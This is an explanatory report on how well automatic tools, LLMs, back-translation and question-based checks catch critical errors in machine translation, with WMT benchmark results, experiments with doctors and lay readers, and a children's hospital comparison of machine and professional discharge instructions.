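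WMT's 2022 definition of a critical error is close to the one given earlier, but adds reputational and religious implications. It lists three kinds of error: mistranslation, deletion (omission) and "hallucination", which in this task means any critical content missing from the source, even a small addition.

### The 2021 categories

Specia's *Critical error categories and examples* sets out five categories of critical error for the professional translators who labelled the 2021 data. Its examples show the machine output translated back into English, but the translators worked with the output itself.

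| Category | Source | Faulty translation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (hate, violence or profanity) | you're hurting the planet | may the planet kill you |
| Health or safety risk | Wash your hands, or you will catch the coronavirus | You will catch the coronavirus |
| Named entities | LG releases new smartphone | Samsung releases new smartphone |
| Sentiment or negation | Don't buy this product! | Do buy this product! |
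| Numbers, dates, times and units | The meeting is at 8am | The meeting is at 8pm |

The translators recorded the category of error, but competing programs only had to predict whether a sentence contained any critical error. Faithful translations of toxic or dangerous content did not count as errors, which is the right rule for translating a witness who quotes a threat.

Specia also told the translators to ignore awkward style, grammatical slips and small changes in meaning. Her examples of harmless changes include "I would strongly recommend" becoming "I would recommend", and "Just noticed this" becoming "We have just noticed this". That is reasonable for the online comments in this data, but in a witness statement an added "we" can put a second person at the scene. Omitting "by the police" from an account of a beating does not clearly fit any of the five categories, because "the police"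 is not a name. A detector trained on these labels may therefore miss errors that could decide an asylum claim.

### The Matthews correlation coefficient

WMT's main score for these yes-or-no answers is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Its formula uses four counts: the errors a detector flags (true positives, TP), the errors it misses (false negatives, FN), the sound translations it flags by mistake (false positives, FP) and the sound translations it passes (true negatives, TN).

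$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

On the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), a perfect detector scores 1, guessing scores about 0, and a detector that is always wrong scores −1. Plain accuracy would be misleading because critical errors are rare. If 2% of translations contain one, a program that never flags anything is right 98% of the time, but its MCC is 0 by convention.

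### Artificial errors in the 2022 task

In 2022 the organisers switched to news text and created the errors themselves. Some of their changes left visible traces. One translation from Portuguese should have named the head of the Bank of Japan as an example, but reads "A few observers, have suggested that China might consider tightening controls." A stray comma remains where the name was. In another, an inserted phrase makes the sentence ungrammatical. Other changes are harder to see, such as European company boards becoming US ones, or 5% becoming 0.7%.

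WMT's baselines show how much training on artificial errors matters. The first baseline used an ordinary quality score and had no such training. It flagged the lowest-scoring 5.5% of English–German sentences, matching the share that contained an error. Only 16% of its flags were right, for an MCC of 0.11. The second baseline was trained on errors that the organisers had made in the same way as the test errors. About 90% of its flags were right, for an MCC of 0.89. The organisers concluded that the task was easy for any model with that training, and strongly encouraged teams not to use the training data.

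### LLMs as detectors

Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026), in *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, tested LLMs of several sizes as detectors of critical errors in English–German translation. They used the WMT data from 2021 and 2022 and a newer set, SynCED-EnDe 2025, in which half the translations contain an error. The errors in SynCED-EnDe are artificial, and the examples were checked by hand. Only the 2021 data contains errors that translation systems made in ordinary use.

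In the basic prompt, Chopra and colleagues gave the LLM a sentence and its translation and told it to answer "ERR" for a major error (a shift in meaning, an omission or an inaccuracy) or "NOT" otherwise. They also tried adding eight labelled examples, using longer prompts that listed Specia's categories, and taking a majority vote of three answers. They then fine-tuned (further trained) three of the models on about 171,500 labelled pairs. For comparison, they included older language models such as XLM-R, which classify text but do not write it.

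The table gives the MCC for a selection of these.

| Model and method | WMT 2021 (natural errors) | WMT 2022 (artificial) | SynCED (artificial, hand-checked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R-large, classifier | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, basic prompt | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B, basic prompt | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, basic prompt | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
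| GPT-4o, vote of three | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, fine-tuned | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

Chopra and colleagues summarise the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini's MCC as 0.92 to 0.94, which leaves out its score of 0.51 on natural errors. That is the best result on the 2021 data, but judging by the other scores published with it, about one verdict in five was wrong. The study's general conclusion that LLMs outperform the older classifiers also needs qualifying, because on natural errors XLM-R beat every LLM that had not been fine-tuned.

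Increasing model size improved results less consistently than fine-tuning did. With the basic prompt, the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA did much worse than the 70-billion one, but after fine-tuning it overtook GPT-4o on both WMT sets. About nine-tenths of the fine-tuning data came from WMT 2022, so the improvement on that set is probably due largely to the effect the organisers had warned about.

Artificial errors are easier to detect partly because of how researchers make them. For *XQ-MEval* (2026), for example, an LLM deletes one important phrase and leaves the rest unchanged, whereas the text around a natural omission often hides the gap. Chopra and colleagues attribute the low scores on the 2021 data to subtler changes in meaning.

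The results are not broken down by error type, so it is unclear whether the LLMs missed omissions more often than changed numbers or names. They do show that some models flagged too many sentences. The 2022 test set has 951 errors in 17,280 sentences. Judging by its scores, GPT-4o with the basic prompt found nearly all of these errors, but almost two-thirds of its flags were false alarms. The small LLaMA flagged about four in five sentences.

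The longer prompts told the models to answer "NOT" when uncertain. With its version of the prompt, GPT-OSS-120B found only about one in ten natural errors, judging from its scores. A hospital would probably want the models to flag an error when uncertain, even if that caused more false alarms.

### How quality estimation models work

A critical error detector classifies a translation as either containing a critical error or not. A quality estimation (QE) model predicts how good a translation is, usually as a score, without comparing it to a human translation. Users can turn the score into a yes-or-no decision by choosing a threshold and checking every translation that scores below it.

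COMETKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX-QE are widely used QE models. Each starts from a language model that has already learned from text in about a hundred languages, and its developers then train it on translations that people have scored. COMETKiwi produces a score in three steps:

1. The program joins the source and the translation into one text and splits it into tokens.
2. The network computes a vector for each token. Every vector depends on the surrounding tokens in both languages, so the vector for a German word can reflect whether the English contains anything that matches it.
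3. The program combines these vectors into one, and a small final network converts the result into a score.

In training, the developers adjust the network to reduce the average squared difference between its predictions ŝ and the human scores s for N translations:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{s}_i - s_i)^2$$

xCOMET has a second output, which labels each token of the translation as correct or as part of a minor, major or critical error. A run of flagged tokens forms an error span that a reviewer can go straight to. MetricX-QE predicts a penalty between 0 and 25, so lower scores are better.

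Error spans are useful for additions and mistranslations, but they cannot mark missing words. For an omission, xCOMET can only lower the score or flag the words next to the gap.

Newer evaluators often prompt a general LLM to list translation errors. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes one that runs GPT-4.1 mini three times, with separate passes for categories such as fluency and accuracy, and merges the results. The merged list supplies the error spans and the score, and if it is empty, the translation counts as error-free. If the LLM overlooks an error, the spans and score will be wrong, and the translation may be wrongly counted as error-free.

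### Scores for partly complete translations

In *M²PO*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran the largest versions of COMETKiwi and xCOMET on the HalOmi translations. They also had Gemini 2.0 Flash estimate how much of the source each translation covered. The averages below are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Human label | COMETKiwi | xCOMET | Coverage estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No omission | 64.3 | 79.5 | 81.0 |
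| Partial omission | 36.1 | 52.9 | 60.5 |
| Full omission | 9.4 | 16.1 | 8.7 |
| No hallucination | 63.7 | 76.8 | 85.0 |
| Partial hallucination | 24.3 | 36.4 | 48.5 |
| Full hallucination | 9.8 | 16.4 | 9.3 |

Wang and colleagues describe a "systematic blind spot" for partial errors. On average, both QE models still scored partial omissions well below complete translations, but some badly incomplete translations in the 30% to 80% coverage range scored highly. The average log-probability from a translation LLM, GemmaX2-28-9B, kept rising with coverage through that range, so the unreliability there was specific to the two QE scores.

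Correlations with the human labels also suggest that the QE models are weak at detecting omissions. Including the partial cases lowered xCOMET's correlation with the omission labels from 0.73 to 0.62 and COMETKiwi's from 0.66 to 0.54. Part of this drop is expected, because extreme cases are easier to tell apart, and the coverage estimate's correlation also fell, from 0.80 to 0.72. For hallucinations, including the partial cases lowered the QE models' correlations by only about 0.03.

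One of the study's examples is a German instruction to recycle only completely emptied containers. A translation that lost both "only" and "completely" scored 69 on COMETKiwi, while one that kept "only" scored 45. xCOMET correctly scored the one that kept "only" higher, but by just two points, 88 to 86. The meaning of a medicine instruction can also depend on the word "only".

*AskQE* (2025) compares xCOMET and MetricX-QE scores for artificial changes, some harmless and some critical. These are the average xCOMET scores for translations from English, where higher is better.

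| Change | Spanish | French | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym (harmless) | 0.882 | 0.845 | 0.611 |
| Addition that affects the meaning | 0.885 | 0.842 | 0.534 |
| Omission | 0.870 | 0.830 | 0.517 |
| Altered meaning | 0.712 | 0.573 | 0.491 |

In Spanish and French, translations with critical additions or omissions scored almost the same as those with a harmless synonym. MetricX-QE scored the critical additions better than the synonyms in both languages. A threshold low enough to pass ordinary rewording would therefore pass many of these errors too. Thresholds also can't be reused across languages. Hindi translations with a harmless synonym scored lower on average than Spanish ones with an altered meaning. A hospital that set one xCOMET threshold for both languages would either send its Hindi reviewers many false alarms or miss serious errors in Spanish.

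### The 2026 tasks

By 2026 WMT had moved on to broader evaluation tasks. WMT (2026) asked teams to mark error spans, predict a quality score and identify translations with no errors. It also invited researchers to submit challenge sets, examples built to make automatic evaluators fail. The official tasks covered 21 language pairs, including English into Egyptian Arabic, Russian, Ukrainian and Thai. None was into English, which an English-speaking asylum office needs for testimony, and none involved Somali, Pashto or Dari.

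For the human standard, annotators compared the output of several systems, marked errors as minor or major, and scored each translation. *In the Blind* (2026) counts 561,481 marked errors across 48 systems, 49.1% of them major, but finds the error-type field empty for every one, so little can be learned from the data about omissions.

In the error-span task, a program can report a minor or major omission in a separate field. But the scoring steps in the WMT (2026) rules compare only marked stretches of the translation and do not mention this field. A program earns credit according to how much its spans overlap with the annotators'. If the annotators marked "20 miles" and the program marked only "miles", everything it marked was right, but it found only five of the eight characters. Minor errors count a quarter as much as major ones.

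WMT also converts the spans into a quality score by subtracting 10 points from 100 for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one, so one major error lowers the score as much as four minor ones. A medicine label with the wrong dose and a correct but clumsy one could both score 90, which makes the score a poor basis for deciding which translation to check.

The third task, detecting error-free segments, is the closest to what a hospital or court needs to decide which translations a person should check. Programs must label each segment, usually several sentences long, as error-free or not, without using a human translation for comparison. Under the WMT (2026) definition, a segment is error-free only if annotators marked no errors in it and scored it at least 85. Errors include problems with style, formality and local conventions, as well as any failure to follow the translation instructions.

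This is much stricter than the 2021 task, which ignored style and grammar. A translation that passes should be safe to use if the label is right, but many that fail will have only harmless faults. If a hospital sent every failed translation to a translator, the dangerous errors would be mixed in with harmless ones in a long queue.

WMT warned that the threshold of 85 depends on how people annotate and score, and should not be applied to other scores without checking. *Pterodactyl* (2026), which describes an entry built on GPT-5.4, points out that no one could know the human standard in advance because WMT was using side-by-side annotation for the first time. The system's developers had tested it on only two language pairs with comparable annotations.

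Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues presented the official findings in Budapest in October 2026. Their paper's subtitle, as listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, is "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". This is good news for institutions that can't send confidential records to an outside company. *CompactQE*, by Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, had made a similar case for LLMs with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which produce a score, a list of errors and a corrected translation in a single pass.

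Their evidence is mainly that the models rank translation systems much as people do. This helps a hospital choose a system, but it doesn't show that the models can find the one bad sentence in a letter. In the previous year's competition, large LLMs ranked systems well, but older metrics with access to a reference translation did better on individual segments (*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, 2025). A nurse or court clerk has no reference translation to give such a metric. The same paper describes accurate error detection, and the balance between missed errors and false alarms, as persistent challenges.

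A separate 2026 competition, AlexandriaX, tested how well systems locate errors in Arabic dialects. *Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026) reports that the best of six entries scored 0.498 on the main measure. Most of that entry's failures came from missing errors or marking their boundaries incorrectly. It could usually name the type of error once it had found one.

### Twenty errors in a thousand sentences

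Even a fairly good detector produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a hospital translates 1,000 sentences, 20 of which contain a critical error. Its detector finds 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, roughly the false-alarm rate that GPT-4o's scores imply on the 2022 data. The detector would then flag 16 sentences with critical errors and 98 without.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
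|---|---|---|---|
| Critical error | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No critical error | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 flags (about 14%) are correct. The MCC is 0.31, close to what several LLMs scored on natural errors with the basic prompt.

The result depends heavily on how common errors are. In the next table, the detector is the same and only the number of errors changes.

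| Errors per 1,000 sentences | Errors found | Errors missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (as in SynCED) | 400 | 100 | 50 | 89% | 0.70 |
| 55 (as in WMT 2022) | 44 | 11 | about 95 | 32% | 0.46 |
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 98 | 14% | 0.31 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | about 100 | 4% | 0.16 |

A system's score on a test set in which half the translations are wrong is a poor guide to how many of its flags will be correct in a hospital. Some of the gap between SynCED and the WMT sets in Chopra and colleagues' results may come from the different shares of wrong translations rather than from the difficulty of the errors.

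The detector in the example is still useful to reviewers. A translator who checks the 114 flagged sentences reads about 11% of the text and can correct 16 of the 20 errors, whereas the same number of sentences picked at random would contain about two. But after dozens of false alarms, a reviewer may start to accept flagged sentences without checking them carefully.

The saving shrinks if the reviewer has to read whole documents. Suppose the 1,000 sentences make up 40 discharge letters of 25 sentences each. If the flags are independent of one another, about 95% of the letters will contain at least one, so only two of the 40 could go out unread. A hospital whose translators read every flagged letter in full will save almost nothing. If they check only the flagged sentences, the four missed errors will stay in the letters and could affect one letter in ten.

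Releasing unflagged text without review is therefore a different decision from using flags to choose what to check first. About one in 220 of the 886 unflagged sentences contains an error, compared with one in 50 of all sentences before flagging. That rate may be acceptable for a parking notice. For doses or court deadlines, where one missed error can do serious harm, a qualified translator would still need to read the unflagged sentences.

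A more sensitive setting would miss fewer errors and raise more false alarms. If it found 19 of the 20 errors but wrongly flagged 30% of the correct sentences, the translator would have to check 313 sentences, nearly three times as many, and one error would still go unflagged.

These percentages are assumptions, and a hospital or court would need its own. Vendors' figures may not be comparable, because there is no standard way to evaluate QE tools. Slator's *AMTA Launches Working Group to Standardized Translation Quality Estimation Evaluation* reports that the Association for Machine Translation in the Americas has set up a group to develop one.

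An institution can measure its miss rate by having translators check a random sample of unflagged sentences, but the sample has to be large. At the rate in the example, 600 unflagged sentences would contain only two or three critical errors. Even if the translators found none, the true rate could be as high as about one in 200.

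## Doctors judging translations they cannot read

When a doctor gives a patient instructions machine-translated from English into Chinese, each can read only the version in their own language, so neither can compare the two. An asylum officer reading an English translation of a Dari statement is in the same position as the patient, with a fluent translation but no way to read the source.

People who cannot read one of the two languages miss errors even when asked to judge the translation. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, tested 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, D.C. Each visitor saw Spanish messages about places in the museum, with English translations, and chose which of two photographs showed each place. In one message, the writer had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, which matched a photograph of a floor. The faulty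 translation began "Write letters and signs", which better fitted the other photograph, of a wall of sticky notes.

Visitors with little or no Spanish chose the wrong photograph more often when the translation was misleading. Those with no Spanish did not even rate clumsy English below good English, but there were only 63 of them, so the test could have missed a small difference. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people often relied on bad translations because they had no way to check them, not because they assumed the translations were correct. If so, telling staff to be careful will achieve little unless they can also check the translations.

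### When health and care staff use translation tools

Britain's National Health Service advises against machine translation, but its staff use it. In a survey of British public service workers, including health and social care staff, 828 said they had used it at work, mostly through free tools and without any formal arrangement. Some conversations were minor, such as asking whether a patient was thirsty, but others were central to care, such as taking a history in the emergency department, explaining a treatment or advising on doses. Twenty-one respondents brought up consent, although no question mentioned it.

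Staff often used a translation tool because an interpreter was unavailable, slow to arrive or never came, especially at night. One theatre nurse used one to position a patient on the operating table after the connection to a remote interpreter crashed. Some patients preferred using a tool, and 15% of the 828 respondents said it was the other person who had started using it. A dementia support worker used one to calm distressed patients who would otherwise have needed restraint and sedation. For those patients, a mistranslation was probably less dangerous than being unable to communicate with staff.

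Other uses are harder to defend. Some staff used the tool only for medical terms that a patient with reasonable English did not know, but systems are more likely to get difficult terms wrong. A trainee psychologist who spoke English and some French used it for letters in Vietnamese and Polish. Respondents were largely satisfied, and none described a translation that directly caused a death or a similar catastrophe. But most could not read the other language, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that the translations were accurate.

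### The experiment with 65 doctors

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, tested two aids for doctors who cannot read the translations they are judging. They took 28 sentences from six emergency department discharge instructions and translated them into Chinese with Google Translate. Three bilingual doctors then judged whether each translation conveyed the meaning of the source and how much clinical risk it carried. The doctors found 13 of the 28 inadequate and rated nine as at least a moderate risk. These shares are far higher than in ordinary discharge instructions because the researchers chose sentences prone to errors.

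The participants were 65 doctors who knew no Chinese. They first saw each sentence and its translation with no aid, decided whether to give the translation to a patient who read only Chinese, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then judged the same sentences again with one of two aids, which the researchers assigned at random:

- Thirty doctors saw a label based on a quality estimation (QE) score. The label said that the translation was consistent with the source, kept most of its meaning, or kept only some of it.
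- Thirty-five doctors saw a back-translation, meaning Google Translate's own translation of the Chinese back into English.

The instructions told the doctors to assume that an interpreter had already gone over the sentence with the patient, and to ignore legal risks.

The main measure was confidence-weighted accuracy, which rewards confidence in right decisions and penalises it in wrong ones:

$$\text{CWA} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} d_s \cdot \frac{c_s}{5}$$

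Here S is the number of sentences, c is the doctor's confidence, and d is 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one. A wrong decision made with full confidence counts against the doctor five times as much as one made with the lowest confidence.

The average score, multiplied by 100, rose from 11.2 without an aid to 19.6 with the QE labels. With back-translation, it rose only from 7.9 to 8.6. Even 19.6 is modest, since a doctor who always chose the middle confidence rating and was right two times in three would score 20.

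The result was very different for the dangerous sentences. The table gives the share of doctors who correctly withheld the translation.

| Content of the sentence | Clinical risk | With back-translation | With QE label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and the drugs to resume | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Surgeons drained the patient's knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Two antibiotics, with doses | High | 94% | 53% |
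| Drink fluids to stay hydrated | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Fainting caused by a vasovagal response | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Norco (an opioid painkiller): no drinking or driving | Moderate | 71% | 43% |

The QE labels explain much of this gap. Both high-risk translations were labelled as keeping most of the meaning, which was the middle label, and about half or more of the doctors who saw that label would have handed them over. A translation can keep most of the meaning of a prescription and still get the dose wrong. The middle label also covered only QE scores from 0.072 to 0.101, on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers had set those limits using one doctor's judgements of 125 other sentences. Ten of the 28 translations fell within them, and six of those were inadequate.

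Two of the nine riskier translations received the top label. The life-threatening one received the lowest label, but a fifth of the doctors who saw that warning would still have given the translation to a patient.

The back-translation group did better on inadequate translations, while the QE group did better on adequate ones. Some of the back-translation group's success may come from general wariness, since a doctor who withheld every translation would catch all the inadequate ones. Afterwards, that group rated its confidence in using Google Translate in clinical work at 1.6 out of 5, while the QE group rated its confidence in the QE system at 2.6.

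Confidence-weighted accuracy counts withholding a good translation and handing over a bad one as equally serious errors, but a hospital would not. If an interpreter has already explained the instructions, a patient who doesn't get a good translation loses a written reminder, while one who gets the wrong antibiotic dose could be seriously harmed. Back-translation is then the better aid, despite its lower overall score. If the patient has had no other language help, withholding a good translation does more harm, and the choice is less clear.

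### Why back-translation can mislead

A back-translation is the result of two translations, and only the first matters to the patient. An omission in the first usually shows up in the back-translation. In an example from *AskQE*, the English source gives the genome size of coronaviruses as 26.4 to 31.7 kilobases, but the Spanish gives only the upper figure. The back-translation therefore has only 31.7 as well, and an English reader who compares it with the source can see that something is wrong.

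Now suppose the source is "Take one tablet every six hours as needed for pain." The Spanish is *Tome una tableta cada seis horas para el dolor*, which omits "as needed". The phrase "as needed for pain" is so common in English prescriptions that the return translation could well supply it, and the doctor would then see the original sentence word for word. The patient would read an instruction to take a painkiller every six hours, in pain or not. (This second example is invented.)

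To estimate how often this happens, *AskQE* planted omissions in translations from English into five languages and had GPT-4 judge whether each was still visible after back-translation. About 87% were, ranging from 83% for Tagalog to 90% for French. The other 13% or so were no longer visible.

Back-translation can also introduce errors. One of the doctors' sentences began "You were in the hospital", and its back-translation began "You are in the hospital". Chinese verbs do not mark tense, so the change could have come entirely from the translation back into English. A doctor who rejected the Chinese for that reason might be withholding an accurate translation.

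A good back-translation also does not prove that the translation is good. In *Can machine translation match human expertise?*, a study of patient questionnaires, back-translations scored much higher than the translations on METEOR, a measure of overlap with a reference text. In most of the languages, human translations had the lowest back-translation scores, probably because a natural translation is harder to turn back into the original wording than a word-for-word one.

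Back-translation by a professional who has not seen the source is a more independent check. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* used this method to assess translated speech. The method suits a study or a standard leaflet better than a busy ward at night.

Back-translation also helps only people who can read the source language. An asylum officer who can read only the English translation would gain nothing from seeing it translated back into Dari, but the applicant could use the back-translation to check the statement.

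### Checking with questions

Comparing two long English texts is tedious, and a reader can easily miss one changed word. *AskQE*, published in 2025, splits the comparison into short questions:

1. An LLM lists the separate facts in the source, and a second program removes any that the source does not support.
2. Another LLM writes questions about those facts, about three per sentence.
3. Google Translate turns the translation back into English.
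4. The LLM answers every question twice, once from the source and once from the back-translation.
5. The program compares each pair of answers and averages their similarity.

The three questions about the genome sentence cover the range, the lower limit and the upper limit. The answers from the source are "26.4 to 31.7 kilobases", "26.4 kilobases" and "31.7 kilobases", while the answer from the back-translation is "31.7 kilobases" each time. The three pairs of answers have F1 scores, which measure shared words from 0 to 1, of 0.67, 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.72. The answers are more useful to a doctor than the average score because they show that the lower limit is missing.

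The method can miss the same omissions as back-translation. If the translation drops "as needed" but the back-translation restores it, both answers will include the phrase and the omission will go undetected.

It is also poor at finding additions, because the questions come from the source and nothing prompts the LLM to ask about content that exists only in the translation. In the researchers' tests, translations with a critical addition had an average F1 score of 0.809, almost the same as the 0.816 for translations with a harmless synonym. Omissions were easier to detect, with an average score of 0.746, and reversed or altered meanings were much easier, with an average of 0.475.

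Results on natural errors were less impressive. In simulated decisions to accept or reject biomedical translations, the best version of *AskQE* agreed with professional translators' judgements 75.8% of the time, compared with 63.8% for xCOMET. But a rule that rejected a translation only if more than five answers differed reached 74.2%. Sentences had an average of 3.4 questions each, so that rule can rarely have rejected anything, and accepting almost every translation would have done nearly as well as *AskQE*'s best version.

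### Better decisions or misplaced confidence?

The same research group then tested the method on people in *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025). They asked 72 English speakers with little or no Spanish whether translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Each person judged 20 translations, half of them faulty, first alone and then with one of four aids. The table shows how often they were right.

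| Aid | Good translations | Faulty translations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 51% |
| Errors highlighted in the Spanish by xCOMET | 75% | 55% |
| Short explanation by an LLM | 71% | 68% |
| Back-translation | 81% | 62% |
| Table of *AskQE* questions and answers | 85% | 69% |

Without an aid, participants did no better than guessing on faulty translations. Highlights helped little because they marked words the participants could not read. The question table had the best results, but the participants who used it were already more accurate before seeing it. That group and the back-translation group both improved by about 11 percentage points, and the difference between their final scores was not statistically significant. Nobody judged the translations a second time without an aid, so some of the improvement may come from taking another look.

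The study also provides little evidence about omissions and additions. The errors were artificial, and only two of the ten faulty translations had omissions and only one had a critical addition. Six had reversed or altered meanings, the kind of error *AskQE* detects best.

Aids can also create false confidence. In 37 cases, participants rejected a faulty translation they had first accepted after seeing a back-translation. But in 16 cases they accepted a faulty translation they had first rejected, and in another 52 they accepted it both times. Even with the question table, they accepted almost a third of the faulty translations.

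An earlier experiment found that back-translation made users more confident but did not produce better translations. In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) had 52 English speakers write requests for web forms and translate them into Czech or Estonian. With back-translation as the only aid, confidence averaged 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.59 across all conditions, while translation quality averaged 4.24, compared with 4.19. With highlighted problem words as the only aid, confidence averaged 2.84. Quality was already high, which left little room for improvement. The participants were also trying to produce a good translation rather than deciding whether to use one.

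On balance, these aids improve decisions, but they are safer for rejecting a translation than for approving one. If a dose or a "not" has changed in the back-translation, a doctor has good reason to withhold the text and find a translator. But the translation may still contain an error when the back-translation matches the original, and the match may make the doctor more confident that the translation is correct.

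A warning is also useful only if staff can act on it. If no interpreter is available at night, they can shorten the sentence, replace the jargon and try again. They can also ask the patient to explain the instruction in their own words, which doctors call teach-back. This can reveal an omission that a back-translation has hidden, because a patient who never read "as needed" is unlikely to mention it. But if the reply comes through the same translation tool, it may contain errors too.

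## Seattle Children's Hospital: machine and professional discharge instructions compared

Seattle Children's Hospital sends children home with written instructions on medicines, aftercare and when to come back. In 2024 the hospital usually had no time to translate these before the family left, so it mailed the translations, which arrived days later. By then families had often got through the most dangerous period at home, according to Healthcare Brew's *Seattle Children’s Hospital may soon pilot AI language translation* (2024). A machine could translate the instructions before the family left, but the hospital first needed to know how the machine's errors compared with those of professional translators.

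In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) compared machine and professional translations of 34 sets of instructions that the hospital had issued to patients. Each set was translated into Spanish, Vietnamese, Simplified Chinese and Somali, the hospital's four most common languages after English. They produced the machine translations for the study, so the results are expert judgements of the harm the errors could cause, not a record of harm to children.

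### Why the hospital chose an NMT system

The hospital considered two Microsoft products, Azure AI Translator (an NMT system) and an LLM offered through Azure OpenAI. Its language services staff tried both on two sets of instructions per language and preferred the NMT system. The informatics leaders who would run the tool also strongly preferred the NMT system, because they feared that an LLM would hallucinate.

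The evidence for that fear was mixed. Martos and colleagues support it by citing, among other works, the study by Guerreiro and colleagues described earlier, which found frequent hallucinations in NMT models for low-resource languages. Two sets of instructions per language were far too few to show which product made fewer serious errors.

The hospital then tried to adapt the NMT system using professionally translated patient education documents: 1,917 in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese. Bilingual staff compared the adapted and original versions without knowing which was which. Only the Vietnamese version had improved, so the study used the adapted system for Vietnamese and the original for the rest. Microsoft did not offer this option for Somali, whose translations turned out to need the most improvement.

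Martos and colleagues do not give a date for the version of Azure AI Translator they used, but the hospital was already testing its tool in October 2024.

### How the translators scored errors

The 34 instructions dated from May 2023 to May 2024 and ranged from 76 to 1,177 words, with a median of 243. Most came from templates, and six were entirely free text. Martos and colleagues left out automatic sections such as appointment times, skipped repeated diagnoses and divided the rest into 148 sections of about 30 to 80 words.

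Two professional translators per language, who had not translated any of the texts, scored the sections. They saw the English next to the translation but were not told whether a machine or a person had produced it. Each scored about half the sections, and the same person always scored both versions of a section, so a scorer's strictness affected both. Some scorers may still have recognised machine translations by their style.

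They scored each section from 1 to 5 for fluency, adequacy (accuracy, completeness and suitability for the context), meaning, and the severity of any errors. When a translator was unsure whether an error mattered clinically, two paediatricians scored it. Errors with a severity score of 1, 2 or 3 counted as clinically impactful.

| Severity score | English source | Error in the translation |
|---|---|---|
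| 1: harms the patient | Asthma plan: a child who feels unwell needs rescue and controller medicines | The line about the medicines is missing |
| 1: harms the patient | Check the position of the nasogastric (feeding) tube before each feed | "Test tube" instead of the feeding tube |
| 2: impairs care | Expect changes in sensation after surgery | "Changes in poetry" |
| 3: delays care | Call the cardiologist if the child is limping | "Limping" is unintelligible |
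| 4: unclear effect | Call the doctor about lethargy | "Excessive sleeping" |
| 5: no effect | Call the on-call orthopaedic resident at this number | "On-call" is missing |

Omissions appear at both ends of the scale. A parent who rings the orthopaedic number will reach the right doctor without the word "on-call". But the translated asthma plan includes "I do not feel good" and omits what the family should do about it. Because the shortened plan reads normally, a parent is less likely to question it than an odd phrase such as "changes in poetry".

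Each section has only one severity score, so a section with three serious errors counts once. Martos and colleagues also did not report omissions, additions and mistranslations separately. However, the machine's Chinese translations averaged 4.23 for adequacy but only 3.31 for meaning, which suggests that they usually covered the content but often changed its sense. The Somali translations scored low on both, at 2.59 and 2.31.

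### The results in four languages

The table shows how many of the 148 sections and how many of the 34 whole instruction sets had at least one clinically impactful error.

| Language | Sections, machine | Sections, professional | Whole sets, machine | Whole sets, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 10 (7%) | 10 (7%) | 8 (24%) | 4 (12%) |
| Vietnamese | 60 (41%) | 20 (14%) | 28 (82%) | 13 (38%) |
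| Chinese | 77 (52%) | 29 (20%) | 30 (88%) | 20 (59%) |
| Somali | 136 (92%) | 19 (13%) | 33 (97%) | 11 (32%) |

Only one of the 34 machine-translated Somali sets of discharge instructions was free of clinically impactful errors. A Somali-speaking family would have been better off waiting for a professional translation to arrive by post. In Vietnamese and Chinese, the machine translations contained such errors in about three times as many sections as the professional ones.

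The error rates for professional translation are also high. In Chinese, 59% of the professionally translated sets contained an error that another professional thought could at least delay care. This may partly reflect strict scoring. Different people scored each language, so the table is not good evidence that Chinese professionals do worse than Spanish ones. But a hospital that assumes professional translations have no errors will overstate how much worse machine translation is.

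Martos and colleagues compared the average scores using a non-inferiority test, which is used to check whether a new method is worse than the existing one by more than a margin fixed in advance. They and the hospital's language staff set the margin at 0.2 points. Machine translation passed only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference (the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data) was below 0.2. It failed on every measure in Vietnamese, Chinese and Somali, while the Spanish results were closer.

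| Spanish | Professional | Machine | Difference (95% interval) | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 4.20 | 3.82 | 0.38 (0.23 to 0.53) | No |
| Adequacy | 4.70 | 4.61 | 0.08 (−0.02 to 0.19) | Yes |
| Meaning | 4.54 | 4.46 | 0.08 (−0.04 to 0.20) | No, by a hair |
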